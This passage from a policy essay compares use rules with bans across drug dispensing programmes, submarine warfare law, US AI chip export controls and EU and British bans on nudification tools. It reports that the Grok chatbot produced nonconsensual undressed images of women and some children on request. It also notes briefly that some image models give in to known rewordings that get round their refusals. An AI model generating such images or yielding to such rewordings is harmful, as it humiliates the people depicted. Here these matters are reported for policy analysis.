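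Its replacement, iPLEDGE, started in 2006 and puts wholesalers, pharmacies, doctors and patients in one database. A woman who could become pregnant must wait 30 days between her first negative pregnancy test and the one that allows treatment. Each month she takes another test, names her methods of contraception and answers questions about the risks. She then has seven days to collect the drug. If she misses the deadline for her first prescription, she must wait at least 19 days before the next test.

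Even so, women became pregnant on the drug. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* gives more than 4,600 reported pregnancies between 2006 and 2017. The rate was 0.65 percent in the first year and 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year after that. In IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), the manufacturers report a rate of less than 0.1 percent since about 2017. Such a sudden fall would be surprising, so the two sources may count differently. The manufacturers still counted 184 pregnancies with certain or possible exposure in the programme's sixteenth year.

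It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the strictest conditions. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* compares estimates of exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users:

| Country | Period | Exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1997–2017 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Canada | 1996–2011 | 3.1–6.2 |
| France | 1987–2011 | 0.32–0.95 |

Canada's programme was voluntary, yet its rate was about the same as the American one. Many Canadian women may not have followed the advice to use two reliable methods of contraception, since *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* cites a study in which only 24 to 33 percent took the pill during treatment. The comparison is rough because the American figures include nine years before iPLEDGE and rely on reports to the FDA, which miss many cases, while the Canadian figures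 come from health records.

Evidence from the United States is mixed on whether iPLEDGE worked better than SMART. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a study of one Californian health system, which recorded 29 exposed pregnancies in 9,912 courses of treatment between 2004 and 2008. The risk was significantly lower under iPLEDGE than under SMART. Other data suggest that iPLEDGE made no significant difference.

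Ignorance does not seem to have been the main cause of the pregnancies. In the sixteenth year, more than 96 percent of the women who became pregnant had passed the monthly questions about contraception and birth defects at the first attempt. A pharmacist can confirm that a woman was not pregnant when she took the test, but nobody can check what contraception she uses over the next month, so the tests are better at detecting pregnancies than preventing them. Over 16 years, they kept the drug from at least 516 women who had become pregnant during the initial wait. They also help to shorten exposure, which lasted a median of 16.5 days in the cases with data.

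Thalidomide's excellent American record is therefore probably due in good part to the age and illness of its patients. The dispensing system still kept the drug from women who were already pregnant, which a label could not do.

This kind of control also burdens people who follow the rules. Pharmacies cannot dispense isotretinoin without authorisation from iPLEDGE, and many users could not log in when the system moved to a new website in December 2021. MDedge's *Frustration over iPLEDGE evident at FDA meeting* reports that most members of an FDA panel voted in March 2023 to change the 19-day wait. New rules took effect on 15 November 2026, but NCPA's *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026) notes that pharmacies may still dispense only 30 days' supply at a time, with a new prescription and authorisation each time.

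### The rules for submarines

Navies have long attacked the merchant ships that supply an enemy. Under customary law, a warship could fire on another warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and could sink it only after moving the crew to safety. A large surface warship could do this fairly easily because it had room for prisoners and a merchant captain would have been foolish to fight it.

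Some governments wanted to abolish submarines. Russia proposed a ban at the Hague peace conference of 1899, but the delegates voted it down. At the time, many people thought submarines could only defend coasts. In the First World War, German submarines warned merchant ships at first, but from 1915 they sank many without warning. In May of that year, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people.

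Britain proposed a ban on submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22. According to Scharre and Lamberth, France and other countries replied that the problem was how navies had used the submarine, not the weapon itself. Britain tried again in London in 1930, this time with American support, but Japan and others refused. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) notes that Britain also wanted to protect its large surface fleet.

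The governments agreed on rules for use because they could not agree on a ban. The Washington draft required a submarine that could not follow the rules for merchant ships to let the ship go, but the treaty never took effect. The 1930 London treaty applied the same rules to submarines as to surface ships. A 1936 protocol repeated this, and Germany joined it. Nuremberg.Media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) reproduces part of the text. No warship could sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in "a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near enough for the people in them to be safe.

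### Why navies abandoned the rules

A submarine's main advantage is that nobody can see it. To obey the protocol, a captain had to surface, signal the merchant ship to stop, wait until it did, and examine its papers. The submarine was easy to damage on the surface, and the merchant ship could shoot at it, ram it or report its position by radio. The submarine also had no room to take the crew aboard before sinking the ship.

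Britain armed its merchant ships in both world wars. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had ordered them to ram German submarines if possible, according to the Nuremberg judgment as published by the website PHDN. These were sensible precautions against an enemy that might ignore the rules, but they also made the rules more dangerous for submarine crews to follow. An armed ship that reported submarines to the navy was doing military work, and a submarine captain might not be able to tell it from a harmless one through a periscope.

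German submarines began the war under orders to follow the London limits. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* explains that Germany's prewar regulations contained them. Within weeks, Germany allowed attacks without warning on clearly hostile merchant ships, on ships sailing without lights near Britain, and on ships that used their radios after being told to stop. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, later ordered captains not to rescue survivors, whatever the weather or the distance from land. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States did not try to follow the rules, and its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

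Submarine commanders could obey the protocol, but often only by letting the merchant ship go. Watts cites the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who thought the protocol's supporters were using humanitarian law to make submarines obsolete after failing to ban them. If Parks was right, the rule was close to a ban on the submarine's most valuable use, so its collapse is weaker evidence that conditions fail when they leave a technology useful.

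### The Nuremberg judgment

After the war, the Allied tribunal at Nuremberg tried Dönitz for breaking the protocol, among other crimes. It did not find him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships. But Germany had also declared zones where its submarines sank neutral ships without warning, and the tribunal held that this broke the protocol, which made no exception for such zones.

The tribunal also found that Dönitz's orders against rescue violated the protocol. It rejected the defence that rescue would have endangered the submarine. A captain who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope", according to the judgment reproduced by PHDN.

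The tribunal did not base any of Dönitz's ten-year prison sentence on these breaches. It cited the British order for the Skagerrak and written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, wartime commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who confirmed that American submarines had fought without restrictions from the country's first day in the war. The tribunal had upheld the rule, but it would have been hard to punish a German admiral for something the victors had also done. The defence had pointed out that the 1930 treaty left out a 1922 plan to prosecute offenders, according to a transcript held by Harvard Law School.

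### Comparing the two cases

Thalidomide reaches a patient through a doctor and a pharmacist, and either can refuse the next month's supply, much as a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can refuse requests. The drug's manufacturer also has a strong reason to keep the controls working, because another series of birth defects could end sales. A submarine captain, by contrast, leaves port with the torpedoes already on board. Nobody outside the navy has to approve each attack, and the government that supplied the torpedoes wants him to sink ships.

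Violations at sea were often easy to detect, because survivors could describe a sinking and governments announced some of their departures from the rules. But the other side could respond only by retaliating, which spread the violations. With the drugs, a pharmacist can see that a pregnancy test is missing before dispensing anything, but missed contraception stays hidden until a woman becomes pregnant.

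Obeying the rules was also far harder on submarine crews than it is on thalidomide patients. A patient has to put up with tests, delays and contraception, but she still gets the treatment, and the rules protect her own child. A submarine crew risked their lives by surfacing, and often had to give up the attack, to protect people who were supplying the enemy.

Thalidomide and submarine warfare differ in all three respects, so comparing them can't show which matters most. Isotretinoin shows that having a pharmacist who can refuse to dispense a drug is not always enough. Its American programme works much like the one for thalidomide, and complying is about as burdensome for patients, but far more of them could become pregnant, and no pharmacist can check their most important precaution.

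## AI chip exports and tools that make fake nude images

Governments have already tightened two rules on AI that began as limits on use. Until 2022, American companies could sell powerful AI chips to most buyers in China for any purpose that wasn't forbidden. The United States then restricted the chips themselves, and has since tightened or loosened those restrictions several times. Governments at first acted mainly against people who shared fake nude images, but in 2026 the EU and Britain also banned tools for making them.

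### Chip sales before October 2022

AI companies train their most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US agency that licenses exports of sensitive goods. It at first relied on end-use controls, which forbid sales for particular purposes, such as designing missiles, and end-user controls, which forbid sales to particular buyers, such as a foreign army or a company on a government list. Other sales stayed legal, so in 2021 Nvidia could sell its best chip to a Chinese online retailer but needed a licence to sell it to a Chinese military laboratory.

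The exporter has to apply such a control, and breaks the rule if it sells with "knowledge" of a forbidden use. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. An exporter that asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies has probably complied, even if the chips end up in a weapons laboratory.

US officials can visit a buyer to check that the goods are where they should be, but in China they need the government's cooperation. On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put 31 Chinese organisations on its list of buyers it could not verify. It also warned that companies would face tighter restrictions if their government kept preventing checks.

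An inspector who gets into a data centre can count the chips but can't tell what they will be used for later. The same chips can recommend products to shoppers or simulate a missile. American officials also pointed to military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy that encourages private companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. Under that policy, a company that was honest about its own business might still pass its results to the military.

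These were good reasons to expect that violations would go unnoticed, but they don't show how many buyers had lied. The United States adopted a stricter rule because it could not measure compliance, not because it had found that compliance was poor.

### Limits on the chip

The rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 required a licence to send any chip above a certain performance level to China, whatever its intended use, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. An exporter could now tell from the chip's data sheet and the delivery address whether it needed a licence, much as an inspector can see whether an oil tanker has a ballast tank.

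A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence.

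Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Selling it was legal, and buyers got nearly the same chip. BIS closed the gap in 2023 by dropping the test for data exchange and adding a lower limit for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the relevant limit of 2,400.

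| Date | Main change | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed to send powerful chips to China | Tighter |
| November 2023 | New performance limits; licence also needed for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing | Tighter, but BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Tighter, until the government agreed that summer to grant licences |
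| January 2026 | BIS considers sales of the H200 to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely, and for shipments to five more countries | Tighter |

The export limits were insufficient because Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with them, and China still received chips that the US government considered dangerous. A performance limit is easy to check, but designers can also see from it exactly what they can still sell.

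Some people broke the rules outright. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that a businessman had pleaded guilty to a smuggling scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The prosecutors said the smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. Such cases prove that smuggling happened but not how much of it there was, because they include only people who were caught.

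### Sales reopen under licence

On the day the prosecutors announced the Texas case, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, one of the chips in the case, to approved customers in China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out by replacing a presumption of refusal for such sales with a case-by-case review. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit.

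According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the main conditions for export are that the exporter certifies there is enough supply for American customers, a third party tests the chips in the United States, and safeguards cover who the customer is and who can use the chips remotely. A laboratory can confirm a chip's performance before it leaves the country, but after that the safeguards depend on information about a buyer in China, as the rules before 2022 did.

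Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia, argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology instead of pushing them towards Chinese chips. Opponents replied that China lacked computing power more than anything else, and that its armed forces would benefit from it too. Both arguments are about trade and strategy and don't depend on inspectors having become better at verifying civilian use, so politics best explains this change.

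The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, also ended for political reasons. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration abandoned the rule within four months, after industry and allied governments protested, but BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026.

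### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China, either by renting time on them in a foreign data centre over the internet or by buying them through a foreign subsidiary. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that a sale to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever the company operates. Quartz (2026) reports that this requirement had existed since November 2023, and that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

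The guidance covered sales but left the question of rentals open. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls on shipments.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Computing power is significant if the chips serving these companies have a combined score above 12,000,000. Each H200 scores 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them, far fewer than the tens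 of thousands in a large AI data centre.

Operators may not avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites that function as one. Suppose an operator rents 400 H200s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million, which is below the threshold. If the sites share workloads, BIS counts them together, and the total of 12.6 million requires a licence. If the operator runs them separately, neither site needs one.

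The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre that served only European customers later takes on large Chinese ones, the change may require a licence, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future supplies.

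BIS extended the licence requirement to cover shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it thought buyers there might divert chips to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

It is unclear whether the earlier controls allowed remote access, and so were insufficient, or whether data centres and their suppliers had been breaking them. BIS describes remote access as circumvention, but Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

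The United States has thus returned to a kind of end-use control. The 2022 rule was close to a ban on sending the most powerful chips to China, because any new purpose stayed forbidden until BIS granted a licence. The November rule is a use rule that lets a data centre outside the restricted countries serve anyone, subject to a limit on Chinese customers, and it again depends on what the exporter knows.

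This rule is easier to apply than the rules before 2022, because an operator has to find out who owns its customer, which company records may show, instead of what the customer is calculating. But a customer can hide behind a shell company. The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, and applying that exception will presumably require someone to establish what the chips are doing.

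### The first rules on fake nude images

The first controls on fake nude images restricted how people could use AI tools and the resulting images, but left the tools themselves legal. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbade pornographic images of real people. England and Wales made it a crime in January 2024 to share an intimate image without consent, even if it was fake. An EU directive of 2024 gave member states until June 2027 to create a similar offence. In the United States, a federal law of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images and gave websites a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a request.

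Like dicamba labels, these rules had to restrain a very large number of people one at a time. Anyone with a phone and a photograph could make a fake nude image in seconds. The laws on sharing did not apply to images that were kept private, and when an image was shared, the victim usually found out only afterwards. Michael McNamara, who helped to lead the European Parliament's work on the EU ban, described victims as "left to seek a remedy" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

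Another common remedy, labelling AI-generated images, addresses deception. But a fake nude can humiliate the person shown even when classmates see the label and know it is fake, so a labelling rule can be insufficient even if everyone obeys it.

### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into Musk's social network, X. In December 2025 xAI added a photo-editing feature to Grok. Users replied to women's photos on X by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok publicly posted the resulting pictures, some of which were of children.

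Counts of these images vary widely. The Briefly news digest *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* gives at least 6,700 for 5 and 6 January 2026. That is probably too low, because Bloomberg reported at the time that a researcher had found about 6,700 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and included images of people in swimwear and underwear, so its total covers much more than nudity.

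Much of the problem was that people broke existing rules. xAI's terms forbade pornographic depictions of real people, and a European Commission spokesperson called the images "clearly illegal". But xAI had also made the rules extremely easy to break, and no law specifically required it to prevent such images before releasing the feature.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and about five days later announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Even if this fix had gaps, xAI could change the tool for everyone at once, while police would have had to find the users one by one.

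In the EU, the scandal seems to have been decisive. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, included no ban on these tools. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal" and credits a coalition of 57 members of the Parliament.

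The scandal explains less about Britain's ban on tools. In a letter, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) traced the ban to the government's strategy on violence against women, which was published in December 2025, before the wave of Grok images. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that the scandal did prompt ministers to bring a different measure into force early in 2026, the offence of making or requesting a fake intimate image, which Parliament had created in June 2025.

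### What the new laws forbid

Other governments have considered similar measures. Australia's announced in September 2025 that it planned to restrict access to undressing tools. The EU and British laws are both in force, but their wording differs in important ways. The EU law is in Article 5 of the AI Act, as amended by a regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The British offence is in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

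| | EU | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| Tool | AI that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" | A thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images" |
| What the output shows | "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities" | An adult who appears to be in an intimate state |
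| Consent | Must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" | Relevant to the defence below |
| Safeguards that keep a tool legal | "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" | "all reasonable steps" to prevent images without consent |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover | Three years in prison, a fine, or both |
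| Applies from | 2 December 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

Under the British law, a court asks whether a reasonable person would think that someone had made or supplied the thing for this use. The accused must then prove that they took all reasonable steps. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. Possession alone is not an offence under this section, but Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* lists it among the acts covered by the new offences on image generators. These include a separate offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images.

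The EU also prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards can still be lawful where national law allows them.

### What a general image model must do

Most AI image models can draw people, clothes and bodies, so most could produce a fake nude if nothing stopped them. Companies may still develop that ability in the EU, according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law's restriction begins when a company puts a system on the market or into service.

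A company may not do that if the system's purpose is to make such images without consent. It also may not do so if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse.

The recitals suggest removing certain material from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering prompts and outputs, watching for abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the chance of them. A company must therefore be able to show that its safeguards work. The following cases illustrate how the text would probably apply:

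| Product | Probable status in the EU |
|---|---|
| A website that offers to undress women in uploaded photographs | Prohibited |
| A general image model that does so on request, with no filters | Prohibited |
| The same model with effective, up-to-date filters, whose maker fixes reported failures | Legal |
| A model that refuses direct requests but gives in to a well-known rewording that its maker has ignored | Prohibited |
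| A shopping app that shows customers in swimwear | Legal |
| A tool for adult performers that reliably checks the consent of the person shown | Legal |

The fourth case was contentious. Before the final text, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that companies with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when other people misuse their systems or get round the protections. It was especially worried about open-source developers, who cannot supervise every copy of a model. The final text partly reflects this argument, requiring only reasonable measures and taking account of how the developer distributed the system. But developers must anticipate foreseeable ways of evading their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. Retraining a downloaded model on nude photographs might count as a significant modification, but the Commission's guidelines are still a draft,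 open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The EU law bans purpose-built undressing tools, with an exception for consensual images. For general image models, it sets a rule on use that applies to the company instead of the customer.

The ban also defines nudity narrowly. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly naked people if they show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, so a company could probably still offer a tool that makes such images without breaching the ban, although other laws may apply.

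The EU ban on use covers "deployers" who intend to make the forbidden images, but not those who make them by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager at home who turns a classmate's photograph into a fake nude is therefore left to national criminal law, and the ban works mainly by making such tools harder to find.

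### The first days of the EU ban

Nine of the ten largest undressing websites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, the day the ban began to apply. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) attributes this finding to Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU.

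One afternoon is too short to test any law, and the Greens wanted to press the Commission to enforce this one. The only site that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law. That may be because authorities can more easily act against companies inside the EU, but a single case is weak evidence for this.

The European Commission responded by requesting information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about what they were doing to prevent the spread of undressing apps (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). According to the Commission, users often reach these apps mainly through app stores, so a few large companies could cut off much of the supply. But someone who already knows a website's address can still go there directly.

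## What predicted non-compliance, and what predicted a ban

The use rules that people broke most were not consistently the ones that ended in bans, so non-compliance alone does not explain why governments banned technologies. The table compares the use rules as they stood before anything replaced them. Its ratings are rough judgements, because nobody measured most of these features directly.

| Use rule | Who must comply | Can an inspector tell permitted from forbidden use? | Are the conditions practicable? | Does the user bear the harm? | Delay before harm shows | Does it last beyond the user's control? | Chokepoint | Substitute | Outcome |
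|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines (1980 treaty and army manuals) | Soldiers, then whoever maintains the fence | Rarely in wartime | Rarely | Sometimes, but mostly civilians do | Up to decades | Yes | Factories and army stockpiles | For some tasks | Armies often neglected the conditions; most states joined a ban, and five have left |
| CFC aerosols (US, 1978) | Five CFC makers and the firms that filled cans | Easily | Yes | Everyone shares it | Decades | Yes | CFC makers | Yes | Firms complied, but other uses grew; worldwide phase-out |
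| Asbestos (controlled use) | Factory staff, builders, householders | In factories, but seldom on building sites | Partly in factories, rarely elsewhere | Yes, with families and bystanders | 10 to 40 years | Yes | Mines and importers | For most uses | Often broken and also insufficient; many countries banned it, others allow it |
| Toxic pesticides (Sri Lanka) | Millions of farmers and relatives | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Hours or days | Partly, as leftover stock | Imports | Less toxic products | Often broken and also insufficient; bans product by product |
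| Dicamba (US) | Farmers and contractors | Rarely | On few days | Mostly neighbours do | Within a season | Yes, as vapour | A few registered products | Partial | Broken by some and also insufficient; two cancellations, then re-approval |
| Thalidomide (US, since 1998) | Patients, doctors, pharmacists | Easily for pregnancy tests, not for contraception | Yes | Mostly the unborn child does | Months | Only leftover capsules | The maker and registered pharmacies | For some patients | Good compliance; the use rule has lasted |
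| Submarines (1930 and 1936) | Captains in a few navies | Often, but only after an attack | Rarely | No | None | No | Shipyards working for governments | None | The rule collapsed; submarines stayed legal |
| AI chips (before October 2022) | Exporters and their buyers | Rarely | Yes, but hard to verify | No | Unknown | Yes, after export | A few chip designers | Partial | Compliance unknown; near-ban on sending top chips to China, later loosened |
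| Fake nude images | Anyone with a phone | Only if someone shares the image | Yes | No | Often none | Yes, as copies | App stores and AI companies, in part | Image tools with filters | Widely broken; EU and British bans on tools |

How well people followed a rule was a poor guide to whether a ban came next. American companies obeyed the aerosol rule, and a phase-out followed. Thalidomide patients also obeyed their rules, but the drug stayed legal. Many Sri Lankan farmers could not follow the safety instructions, and the government banned the worst products. Submarine captains abandoned their rules, but no ban followed.

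### Why people broke the conditions

The rules with the worst compliance records required many scattered people to do something difficult where nobody could watch them. A builder sawing an asbestos sheet and a farmer spraying without gloves both avoided expense or discomfort by ignoring the instructions, and an inspector would almost never find out. Growers who waited for the next legal hour to spray dicamba also risked letting the weeds grow too tall.

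The number of users matters less than it seems to, because a few users can cheat too. The Soviet Union had few whaling fleets, but they cheated on a large scale until international observers arrived, which suggests that the chance of detection mattered more than the number of whalers. In Sri Lanka's storage trial, most households that still had pesticides were locking them away at least sometimes after three years with almost no checks. People will often comply with a condition that is easy to follow, even if nobody checks. Having many users mainly makes checking expensive, which matters most when the condition is a burden.

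A rule can fail if it burdens users heavily enough, even when they are few and easy to observe. Submarine captains served under military discipline and often left survivors who could describe what they had done. But obeying meant surfacing beside a ship that might ram them, and their own governments soon stopped asking them to obey. The burden also includes whatever users have to give up. People broke rules against making fake nude images on a large scale, even though obeying took no effort, because those images were exactly what they wanted.

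The table gives little support to the idea that people obey safety rules out of self-interest. Farmers and asbestos workers were among the main victims of the products they handled, but many lacked the money, equipment or information to protect themselves. India and Pakistan managed their minefields carefully, partly because both wanted the farmland back, but their armies also had the time and resources to do it.

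The best evidence on how much it matters whether compliance can be checked comes from the American programme for the acne drug isotretinoin, because it requires the same women to take a pregnancy test and use contraception. Few can skip the test, which the pharmacy checks, but nobody can check whether they use contraception, and some still become pregnant.

When harm is delayed or a hazard persists, rules tend to fail in a different way, because obeying them is not enough to prevent the harm, as with Britain's asbestos limits and the American aerosol rule. When a hazard persists, a rule can also come to depend on people who never agreed to it, such as the villagers who took the fences around minefields to use in their livestock pens.

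### Why governments chose bans

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines. Compliance was probably equally poor for both, but armies valued anti-vehicle mines more, and governments banned only anti-personnel mines.

A good substitute makes a civilian product easier to ban, just as low military value makes a weapon easier to ban. Sri Lanka's product-by-product bans lasted because farmers could buy less toxic insecticides, whereas the sweeping 2021 ban left them without enough alternatives and soon collapsed. A chokepoint makes a ban quick to impose, but people still need an alternative to the banned product.

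Dicamba fits this pattern. It had a chokepoint, it caused visible damage, and its opponents were organised enough to win twice in court, but growers with resistant weeds had few other products and kept asking for it back. Thalidomide, a more extreme example, had few makers and harmed about 10,000 children, yet it still returned because some patients had no equally good treatment.

Restrictions can also lead to substitutes, as when the limits on CFCs gave companies a reason to develop HFC-134a. A government can therefore announce a ban before a substitute is ready, though this is risky if none seems likely.

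The number of producers is a weaker predictor. CFCs had few makers for years before governments banned them, and a small industry can organise against a ban more easily than a large one. Whether producers have a substitute to sell probably matters more. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, whereas an asbestos mine can sell only asbestos. Russia, Kazakhstan and China mine most of the world's asbestos and still allow its use. Brazil is an exception, because its Supreme Court ended domestic use even though the country mined chrysotile asbestos.

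Visible victims and organised campaigns helped bring about the landmine treaty and the EU's ban on undressing tools. They were not enough to get submarines banned, despite the sinking of the *Lusitania* and Britain's campaign. They were not always necessary either, since Sri Lanka's pesticide registrar and a committee of officials banned products without much public attention. Campaigns seem to matter most when a powerful user, such as an army, wants to keep the technology.

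The table leaves out the rules by which governments negotiate. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compare landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons on institutional factors as well as on features of the issue and of the people involved. They argue that campaigners against autonomous weapons have copied earlier successes too closely. The landmine talks show why institutions matter. A conference that needed consensus kept mines legal, and a later one that could decide by a two-thirds vote banned them, although the evidence about mines had hardly changed.

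### "Some gas" and "no gas"

Armies had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against enemies who could retaliate with gas. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asks in *The Strategy of Conflict* why they settled on using no gas at all, when a partial limit might have suited both sides.

The argument begins with a simpler problem, in which two people must divide $100 without talking to each other. Each has to guess what the other will propose, and they can succeed by choosing 50-50 because each expects the other to expect it. An outcome that stands out in this way is now called a focal point. The same logic applies to concessions. A negotiator who retreats from 60 percent to 50 can stop there, but one who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep sliding, because nothing distinguishes 49 from 48.

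Gas presented enemies with the same difficulty. They might have allowed it only against soldiers, only in defence, only from shells or vehicles, or only after a warning. Schelling accepts that some of these limits might have been sensible. But each side would have had to guess which limit the other was following, and a wrong guess could have ended all restraint. Both sides could understand "no gas" without explanation. The general conclusion is that limits reached without full negotiation must differ from the alternatives in kind, not only in degree.

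The First World War had already shown how a rule that allowed some uses of gas could fail. The Hague declaration of 1899 forbade projectiles that spread poison gas, but its wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

The way the submarine rules failed largely fits this argument. Germany made one exception after another, none with an obvious stopping point, and each government could cite the other's conduct. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same.

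Much less of this applies to the domestic cases. Sri Lankan farmers who went without gloves were not doing so because a neighbour had, and the government published its asbestos limit, so nobody had to guess it. Limits of degree can also work when someone measures compliance, as with the Montreal Protocol's percentage cuts. This rules out a general law that only total prohibitions hold, but it is consistent with Schelling's claim, which concerns tacit or haphazard bargaining.

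Numerical limits can also be easy to design around. The American limits on AI chips had this weakness because everyone understood them.

### Whole bans and rules on particular uses

Scharre and Lamberth apply the idea of focal points to the history of arms control and argue that success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. Feasibility covers whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply and check on each other, and how many must agree. This division is close to the one between what predicts a ban and what predicts compliance, although Scharre and Lamberth use both factors to explain a single outcome, the success of arms control.

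They conclude that complete bans on weapons have usually lasted longer than rules that permit some uses and forbid others. Their list of cases counts the submarine rules and the 1980 landmine protocol as failures, and the 1980 limits on incendiary weapons as a mixed success. It counts the bans on poison, on expanding bullets in war and on biological weapons mostly as successes, but the medieval church's ban on crossbows failed.

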